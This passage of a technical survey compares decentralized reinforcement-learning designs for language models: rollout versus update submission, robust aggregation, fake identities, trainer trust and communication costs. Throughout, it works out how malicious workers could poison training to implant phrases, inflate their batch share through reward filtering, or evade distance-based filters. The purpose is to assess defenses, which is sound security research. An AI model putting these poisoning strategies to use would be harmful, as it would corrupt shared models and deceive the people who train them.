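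The trainer must also apply the quota after filtering the rollouts. Grail's trainer drops groups with identical rewards, then ranks the rest partly by how much the advantages within each group vary. An honest worker can't control whether its completions to a prompt all succeed or all fail, but an attacker who fills half of each group with poison and half with gibberish always submits groups with mixed rewards. An attacker who supplies 10 percent of the groups could therefore gain a much larger share of the batch. If the trainer keeps a quarter to a third of all groups, and all of the attacker's groups rank high enough to stay, that share is 30 to 40 percent. Grail's ranking also favors rewards earned with few tokens, so the attacker would need to keep its completions short.

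### Fake identities

A quota per worker gives an operator a reason to register several times. The large worker could divide its 7,000 rollouts among 55 identities with about 127 each, all within a quota of 128. ε would then return to 86 percent, and the operator would hold 55 of the 64 votes under a robust rule.

Grail's fourth-power pay rule makes splitting strictly unprofitable, as Templar Research concludes, but the size of the loss depends on the competition. As a single worker in this example, the large operator would collect nearly all of the pay. With 55 identities it would still collect about 86 percent, because each identity would be about as productive as an honest worker. An attacker who cares more about the model than about pay might accept that 14 percent loss. If a rival also produced 7,000 rollouts, however, splitting would cost the operator almost all of its pay.

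Simple pooling doesn't have this problem, because an operator gains no influence from extra identities unless it also submits more rollouts, and generating rollouts takes compute. This protection is only as good as the model-consistency checks, since handwritten text takes much less compute to produce. The trainer therefore has to choose between a pooled average, which is hard to manipulate with fake identities, and a rule with one vote per worker, which preserves the guarantees about malicious workers. Under update submission, an attacker can make up a vector with almost no compute, so the network has to make identities hard to obtain.

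### Malicious rewards in honest gradients

When workers share groups, an honest worker's gradient depends on other workers' rewards. Suppose four honest completions to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. In a group of only these four, the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If malicious workers add four completions that all earn a reward of 1, the group mean rises from 0.25 to 0.625. The honest success's advantage falls to 0.77, and each honest failure's falls to −1.29.

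The honest workers' advantages used to sum to zero and now sum to about −3.1, so the trainer mostly pushes the model away from what those workers wrote. Because every honest worker in the group is affected in the same way, a robust rule that compares workers with one another can't detect the problem, and theorems like FedPG-BR's don't cover it.

The harm is limited if the attackers choose their rewards without seeing the honest ones. Because the probabilities of all possible completions add up to 1, pushing equally on every completion that the policy samples has no effect on average. For a plain policy gradient, a shifted baseline therefore leaves the average direction unchanged and only adds noise. If p is the policy's success rate and b the baseline, the variance grows roughly in proportion to

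$$p(1-p) + (b-p)^2$$

With p at 0.25, this is 0.188 when b is 0.25 and 0.328 when b is 0.625, so an honest worker would need about 75 percent more rollouts in the second case to estimate the direction equally well. GRPO differs somewhat because it divides by each completion's length and by the group's standard deviation.

Attackers who see the honest rewards first can do more. For instance, they could add successes only to groups in which every honest completion failed. Such a group would normally have no effect, but the added successes give each honest failure an advantage of −1. In the networks that Blagoev and colleagues describe, nodes broadcast their completions to one another, so an attacker might be able to wait for the others' completions before sending its own. A central trainer can keep uploads secret until the round closes.

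The trainer could avoid the contamination by comparing each worker's completions only with one another, but the groups would then be small. In the horizontal network in Blagoev and colleagues' main experiments, four nodes each wrote three completions per prompt. At a success rate of 25 percent, all three rewards are equal in 44 percent of cases, which leaves nothing to learn from. With the full group of 12, this happens in only 3 percent of cases. Separate groups also give attackers the same advantage they have in a vertical network, so the trainer has to weigh protecting the honest gradients against weakening the poison.

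One possible compromise is to use the median of the workers' success rates as the baseline, though nobody appears to have tested this. Suppose four workers write four completions each. Three honest workers succeed once each, and the malicious one succeeds every time. The median success rate is 0.25, so the advantage of each honest success returns to 1.73. However, the advantage of each poisoned completion also rises, from 1.13 under ordinary pooling to 1.73. The trainer would need a robust rule for the gradients as well, or the new baseline would make the attack stronger.

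### Filtering workers or filtering rollouts

Averaging 64 independent rollouts reduces the noise in a worker's gradient to an eighth. A malicious worker that stays within the normal range can then distort its gradient only an eighth as much as it could if the trainer compared single rollouts.

Averaging the 64 rollouts reduces the noise by a factor of eight only if they are independent, and rollouts that answer the same prompt are not. With 16 completions for each of four prompts, the noise from differences between prompts is averaged over only four cases, so it falls by half.

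Comparing workers doesn't help when the corruption is spread across many of them. Suppose 20 workers send 64 rollouts each and an attacker can corrupt 64 of the 1,280, so ε is 5 percent. If all 64 come from one worker, α is also 5 percent. If the attacker corrupts three or four from each worker, α is 100 percent, and a theorem that requires an honest majority no longer applies. Ten corrupted rollouts, one from each of ten workers, are enough to remove the majority, and ε is then only 0.8 percent. An attacker could do this even if every worker is honest, by hiding malicious code in the software that most workers use to generate rollouts.

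A rollout-level filter such as Filtered Policy Gradient doesn't depend on how the corrupted rollouts are distributed. But it compares noisy single episodes, and its guarantee allows some loss of reward no matter how much data the trainer collects. A trainer could filter rollouts within each worker's batch and then combine the workers' updates with a robust rule.

For estimates of a single number, such as a success rate, Chen and colleagues prove that if the data of honest workers are off by at most some amount, the error of a variant of Weighted-Clique grows by at most twice that amount. Suppose two of an honest worker's 64 rewards are false and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The worker's average is then off by at most 0.031. Since the estimator uses only averages and batch sizes, the extra error would be at most 0.063. Applying the result to false rewards in this way is an inference, and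 it doesn't extend to whole gradients.

Another in-between case is an attacker who looks at everyone's data and then decides which workers to take over. Konstantinov and colleagues show that learning is still possible if the attacker takes over fewer than half of the workers. In their bound, the error caused by the attack grows with the fourth root of α instead of with α. When 10 percent of workers are taken over, that factor is 0.56 instead of 0.1. They suspect the difference comes from their method of proof and not from the problem.

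### Storing the gradients

A gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An ordinary trainer stores only one gradient, because it adds each new one to a running total. A robust rule for 20 workers needs all 20 gradients, or 1.28 terabytes. That's too much for a GPU's memory but fits on an ordinary disk. The trainer can load the gradients for one block of the model at a time and compute their median or trimmed mean. A server that receives 20 updates has to store the same amount, so a robust rule over workers takes no more space under rollout submission.

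A filter that works on single rollouts would need hundreds of terabytes of storage for the 4,096 rollouts in one INTELLECT-2 step, as calculated earlier. But if a rule uses only distances between vectors, the trainer can avoid most of this storage. It can reduce each gradient to, say, 10,000 numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of the gradient's coordinates. Squared distances between these short vectors typically differ from the true ones by about 1.4 percent. The short vectors for 20 workers need less than a megabyte, and those for 4,096 rollouts about 164 megabytes. The trainer uses them to decide which contributions to keep, then recomputes the gradients of those contributions and adds them up. This would work for FedPG-BR's filter and for Krum, with slightly looser guarantees because of the errors in the distances. The median and the trimmed mean need every coordinate, so they couldn't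 use this method.

### Guarantee by guarantee

Entries marked "inferred" follow from the reasoning above or from how the designs work, and no published proof or experiment covers them directly.

| Guarantee | Rollout submission | Update submission |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence with an honest majority of workers | Holds under a condition: one gradient and one vote per worker, no malicious rewards in honest workers' groups, and the theorem's own assumptions (inferred) | Holds under a condition: the theorem's assumptions, which include a plain policy gradient instead of GRPO (proved) |
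| Limited loss of reward when a share ε of episodes is corrupted | Holds under a condition: linear values and good coverage (proved) | Fails against malicious workers. Holds under a condition if workers are honest and filter their own episodes (inferred) |
| Correct rewards | Holds under a condition: a program can score the answers, and the trainer or a validator reruns it | Fails, unless workers also hand over their rollouts or someone repeats the work |
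| Rollouts from the assigned model | Holds under a condition: known random seeds and reproducible arithmetic. Weaker checks miss some handwritten text | Fails, with the same exceptions |
| Resistance to fake identities | Holds under a condition: pooling with reliable model checks, or a cost for each identity if workers have quotas or votes (inferred) | Holds under a condition: a cost for each identity (inferred) |
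| Absence of implanted behavior | Fails with pooled averaging (measured). Robust rules give no guarantee either (inferred) | Fails (measured in image classifiers) |

Even where the table lists convergence as carrying over, there is little evidence about how well the rules would work on language models. Zheng and Chen write that researchers in this field usually keep the policy network fixed so that its design doesn't affect comparisons of attacks and defenses. They do the same, using a network with two layers of 64 units, and leave other kinds of policy to future work.

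Applying a robust rule to per-worker gradients would probably weaken the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues. In their text attack, one node of four put the same phrase into all of its completions. Early in training, that node's gradient would differ sharply from the others in the direction that makes the phrase more likely, and a trimmed mean would probably remove much of that difference.

An attacker who expected this could poison fewer completions. In the earlier example, 20 workers have updates of length 1, with only 0.1 of that along the true gradient. Suppose the malicious worker submits mostly honest rollouts, with just enough poison to move its gradient by 0.3 in the phrase's direction. Two honest gradients are typically 1.41 apart, and the malicious one is 1.44 from each of them, so a filter that allows honest distances to vary by a few percent would accept it. The average gradient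 would then have a component of 0.1 in the true direction and 0.015 in the phrase's direction, and the push toward the phrase would recur every round. The convergence guarantee would still hold, because it covers only reward.

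## What does a network give up by leaving the gradient to a trainer?

A network that leaves the gradient to a trainer has to trust one party with every change to the model. That party also does about a fifth of the computing and sees every rollout. In return, workers upload far less data and can use smaller machines. Some designs do without a single trusted trainer, but they tolerate fewer malicious participants, send much more data, or end up with many models instead of one.

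### Trusting the trainer

A dishonest trainer could ignore some workers' rollouts, add poisoned ones, or edit the weights directly, and workers would have trouble noticing. INTELLECT-2's workers compared a checksum of each downloaded checkpoint with one from the training nodes, which shows that the file arrived intact but not how the trainer produced it. The run also depended on trusted relay servers and validators, and on a central service that assigned the work. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the central services as potential single points of failure and plan to replace them with a peer-to-peer system.

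Update submission has the same problem if a server combines the updates, and FedPG-BR also assumes a trusted server. But the server's work is easier to repeat, because anyone who has the 20 updates can compute their median on an ordinary computer, while repeating a trainer's step takes GPUs.

### A fifth of the computation

Jaghouar and colleagues say in one passage that INTELLECT-2's workers used about four times as much compute as the trainer, and in another that they used 4.5 times as much. The trainer therefore used about 18 to 20 percent of the total. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) cites worker-to-trainer ratios of 3.9 to 5.4 for recent large runs, which puts the trainer's share at 16 to 20 percent.

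This share limits how much outsiders can speed up a run. A trainer that hands off rollout generation can finish at most about five times as fast as it would alone, however many workers join. INTELLECT-2's training nodes needed about 22 minutes for each rollout step, and more workers couldn't have shortened that. Extra rollouts would still have been useful, because the trainer kept collecting them until it had a full batch of groups with unequal rewards.

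Update submission spreads the training work across the workers, but each worker needs a machine that can train the model, which rules out many people who could contribute rollouts. Generating text takes about two bytes of memory per parameter. Training with Adam commonly takes about 16, for the weights, the gradient and the optimizer's running averages. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that is 24 gigabytes instead of 3, and for a 32-billion-parameter model, 512 instead of 64.

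Checking the trainer also takes fairly little compute, because the trainer does a small share of the work. If the rollouts, the random seeds and the rule for selecting rollouts are public, a second trainer can repeat every step and compare the weights. This would add about 20 percent to the total compute, whereas giving every job to two workers under update submission doubles it. The two trainers would need reproducible arithmetic, which would slow them down. Templar Research made Grail's code and training data public, so outsiders could have tried this on Grail.

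### Tokens from an unknown distribution

A worker that computes its own gradient has the probabilities it used to sample its tokens. A trainer receives only the tokens, which may come from an older checkpoint or a GPU that rounds differently. If the trainer treats them as samples from its own policy, training moves the model toward the distribution the worker used.

Suppose the trainer's policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the worker's copy gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Both tokens have an advantage of 1, so neither is preferable. The average gradient on the two logits is the difference between the distributions, +0.1 and −0.1, so the first token becomes more likely even though it is no better than the second. The usual corrections need the worker's probabilities, and the trainer would have to trust the worker to report them correctly.

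Fanucci and El Hassani avoid this by changing which token the trainer learns from. Workers sample with Gumbel noise that the network fixed in advance, as in the sampling check described earlier. The trainer uses the same noise to pick a token from its own logits. If its pick differs from the worker's, it keeps the worker's text as context but trains on its own pick. The trainer's picks follow its own distribution, so the pull toward the worker's distribution averages out to nearly zero.

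Reliquary, a Bittensor network that pays workers per verified token, used this method to train a 9-billion-parameter model for 158 steps over 11 days, with tokens from 161 accounts. The trainer replaced 1.21 percent of the tokens, and the operators report that the model improved on all eight held-out benchmarks. All of these figures come from the operators. Their protocol ignores any probabilities that workers report, but it explicitly trusts the trainer and the coordinator that controls the noise.

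The method should also weaken handwritten poison, although this is an inference. If an attacker inserts "Hail to the Thief", the trainer reinforces "Hail" only if its own policy would have picked that word there. Later words are more likely to match, but reinforcing them mostly teaches the model to finish a phrase it still wouldn't start. Fanucci and El Hassani acknowledge two remaining weaknesses. A worker can withhold a group after seeing the results. It can also work out the noise for the whole rollout in advance, so it could look for an opening that leads to the later picks it wants.

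### Megabytes or gigabytes

A batch of 32 prompts with 12 completions each and 1,024 tokens per completion contains 393,216 tokens, or about 1.6 megabytes at four bytes per token. TOPLOC proofs would add 3.2 megabytes. An uncompressed update to a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 1,900 times as much as the text. At 20 megabits per second, the text uploads in less than a second and the update in 20 minutes.

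The size of the rollout text doesn't depend on the size of the model. Reliquary's trainer used about 100 million tokens per step, or 400 megabytes across all workers. A single uncompressed update to its 9-billion-parameter model would take 18 gigabytes.

Compression narrows the gap considerably. In PULSELoCo, a method by Miahi and Belilovsky, several trainers take a few local steps before exchanging pseudo-gradients. They send only the entries large enough to change a weight after rounding to two bytes, and save the rest for later rounds. This reduced each trainer's upload for a 7-billion-parameter model from 30.5 gigabytes, at four bytes per parameter, to 1.77 gigabytes.

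With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trainers sent 3.9 percent of the values after every eight steps. Those values take up about 230 megabytes, plus the space for their positions. Eight batches of text like the one above take up 12.6 megabytes, so the update is still about 20 times as large.

Lidin and colleagues compressed pseudo-gradients by a factor of more than 146 when they pretrained a 72-billion-parameter model. The same factor would reduce an update to a 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 20 megabytes if the uncompressed values take two bytes each, or 41 megabytes if they take four. That would be close to the size of the text, but reinforcement learning may not tolerate the same compression.

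Sparse updates could also interfere with a robust aggregation rule. PULSELoCo averages the updates and counts missing values as zeros. If a server took the median instead, a weight would change only if at least half of the trainers sent a value for it. The trainers' selections probably overlap, because small weights pass the rounding test more easily, but the experiments tested only averaging, so they don't show how well a median would work.

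Both designs also have to send the weights to the workers. INTELLECT-2 took 14 minutes on average to distribute its 62 gigabytes of weights. Sending only what has changed helps here too. In the usual two-byte format, the possible values around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. A typical step in reinforcement learning moves a weight by about 0.000003, so most weights stay the same after rounding.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the rounded weights didn't change in a given step. When they used this sparsity on Grail with 7-billion-parameter models, the trainer sent about 108 megabytes per update instead of 14 gigabytes, and workers could reconstruct the weights exactly. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports a roughly 100-fold reduction. Workers that submit rollouts may therefore download much more than they upload, which suits home connections.

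### Who can read the rollouts?

Submitting rollouts shows the trainer, and in some networks all other participants, everything the model did. Federated reinforcement learning avoids this by having participants send policy updates instead. In *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024) argue against sharing rollouts because they may be private and may be too large. For example, rollouts from a fleet of self-driving cars can contain large amounts of video and sensor data. The bandwidth advantage then shifts from rollouts to gradients. A small control policy with 5,000 weights has a gradient of 20 kilobytes, which is smaller than most photos.

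In an open network where the trainer supplies the prompts, the text of a rollout usually reveals little about the worker. It could reveal much more if workers supplied their own tasks or let the model use their files.

Sending updates still reveals something about the rollouts. Many language models have an input embedding table, separate from the output layer, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In a plain gradient, only the rows for tokens in the text can be nonzero, so a server can see which tokens the rollouts contained. Workers receive the current weights in both designs, so neither design can keep the model secret from them.

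### Peers that agree on the weights

Jordan and colleagues present two methods, one with a trusted server and one without. In ByzPG, the method with a server, each worker occasionally collects a large batch of rollouts and sends the server a gradient, and the server combines these gradients with a robust rule. In all other rounds, the server collects a few rollouts itself and uses them to correct its previous estimate. Unlike FedPG-BR's proof, theirs assumes a limit only on the variance of the gradients, so a few honest gradients may lie very far from the true one. ByzPG tolerates any share of malicious workers below one half.

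DecByzPG removes the server and lets every peer do its job. This creates a new problem, because a malicious peer can send different gradients to different peers. Their weights would then drift apart, even though all the honest ones follow the protocol. Each round therefore ends with an agreement step:

1. The peers use a shared random seed to decide whether this round uses large or small batches.
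2. Each peer generates rollouts, computes a gradient and sends it to all the others.
3. Each peer combines the gradients it has received with a robust rule and updates its own weights.
4. The peers exchange their weights several times and move closer together.

Each exchange in the last step at least halves the largest distance between the weights of most honest peers, so ten exchanges reduce it by a factor of at least 1,000. The agreement step can shift the average of their weights, but only by a bounded multiple of their initial distance. The proof requires fewer than a quarter of the peers to be malicious. A peer that loses its connection counts as malicious, because the proof treats missing messages as an attack.

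Let s be the target for the length of the policy gradient. Leaving out constants, the number of rollouts each peer needs grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\alpha^{3/2}}{s^4} + \frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{K s^4} + \frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{K^{1/2}s^3} + \frac{1}{K s^3}$$

where K is the number of peers. With a trusted server, only the last two terms remain. The first term is the main cost of removing the server, because it doesn't shrink as more peers join. For s = 0.1 and 10 percent malicious peers, the expression is about 390 for 100 peers and 330 for 1,000. With a server, it is 42 and 11. One honest agent working alone would need 1,000.

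The figures for the server version can't keep falling, though, because every worker has to collect a large batch in the first round. However many workers join, the size of that batch is at least proportional to α/s², which is 10 in this example.

In the experiments, 13 peers learned to balance a pole and land a simulated spacecraft. Three of them were malicious, the most that the theorem allows. They acted at random, sent large random vectors, or chose their gradients to bring the average of all gradients close to zero. DecByzPG learned nearly as well as an unprotected version did without attackers, and faster than a single honest agent.

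Language models are far too large for this much communication. With 13 peers and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each peer would send 3 gigabytes of weights to 12 others, or 36 gigabytes per exchange. Ten exchanges would take 360 gigabytes per peer for every training step.

### A model for every node

Nodes don't have to agree on the weights if each one keeps its own model. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, SAPO, which Gensyn developed for networks like RL Swarm. As in the networks that Blagoev and colleagues describe, nodes share completions as text and do their own scoring and training. In SAPO, each node also brings its own questions and chooses which of the other nodes' completions to train on. The models can differ in size and design.

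In the main experiment, eight nodes each trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on logic and arithmetic puzzles for 2,000 rounds. Every node trained on eight groups of completions per round. The table shows the total reward of all nodes for different mixtures of their own and other nodes' groups.

| Own groups | Groups from other nodes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
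| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

Nodes that trained on an even mixture of their own and shared rollouts got 94 percent more reward than nodes that trained alone. Part of this gain may come from filtering, because nodes dropped shared groups with zero advantages, while a node training alone had to use everything it generated. When nodes relied mostly on others' rollouts, their rewards rose and fell sharply. Amico and colleagues suggest that weaker nodes' answers held back stronger nodes and that the shared pool contained too few good completions.

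In a public demonstration with thousands of nodes, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did significantly better in the network than alone after about 175 rounds, but Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters did about equally well either way. The nodes picked shared completions at random without filtering them.

No single party controls all the models in SAPO, and a node that distrusts the others can ignore their completions. But Amico and colleagues report no experiments with attackers, and the filter they used could help one. Suppose one of the eight nodes is malicious and every node shares the same number of groups. The attacker then writes one in seven of the groups an honest node receives, which is about 7 percent of that node's training data if half of the data comes from other nodes. If the filter drops half of the honest nodes' groups because their rewards are equal, but keeps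 all of the attacker's because their rewards are unequal, the attacker's share rises to 12.5 percent. The attacker also writes whole groups, as in the vertical attacks by Blagoev and colleagues, which stayed effective at low shares.

Computing the rewards locally offers limited protection because the node that sends a question also sends its answer. An attacker could send a false answer and completions that match it. The receiver is safe only if it can work out the answer itself, as a program can for many of these puzzles.

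Nodes can contribute completions to SAPO without training, but those that train need enough memory to do so. The network ends up with many separately trained models, and someone who wants one strong model can't simply combine them.

### Several trainers, many workers

A network could also divide the gradient computation among several trainers, which would each receive rollouts from outside workers and exchange pseudo-gradients with one another. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest this for future runs and expect it could allow another tenfold increase in compute. Miahi and Belilovsky tested the exchange with four trainers and found that those using PULSELoCo learned about as well as trainers that sent complete pseudo-gradients. They assumed honest trainers and used plain averaging. Their runs on Grail used the compressed weight downloads but not this exchange.

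If workers and trainers are outsiders who may be dishonest, the network needs defenses at both levels. Suppose five trainers receive rollouts from 20 workers each, and an attacker controls five of the 100 workers. If all five send rollouts to the same trainer, they supply a quarter of its batch, and a robust aggregation rule may detect that its update differs from the others. If each trainer has one of them, every batch is 5 percent poisoned and all five updates shift in the same direction. No update then stands out when the rule compares trainers, so each trainer has to check its rollouts and limit the influence of individual workers before it computes an update.

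Those checks can't stop a malicious trainer, which can ignore its rollouts and send any vector. If a trusted server combines the updates, a robust rule needs at least three trainers to tolerate one malicious one. Without a server, DecByzPG requires fewer than a quarter of the trainers to be malicious, so the minimum rises to five. The trainers could also publish their rollouts and the details of each local step, so that another trainer can recompute a suspicious update from the same batch.
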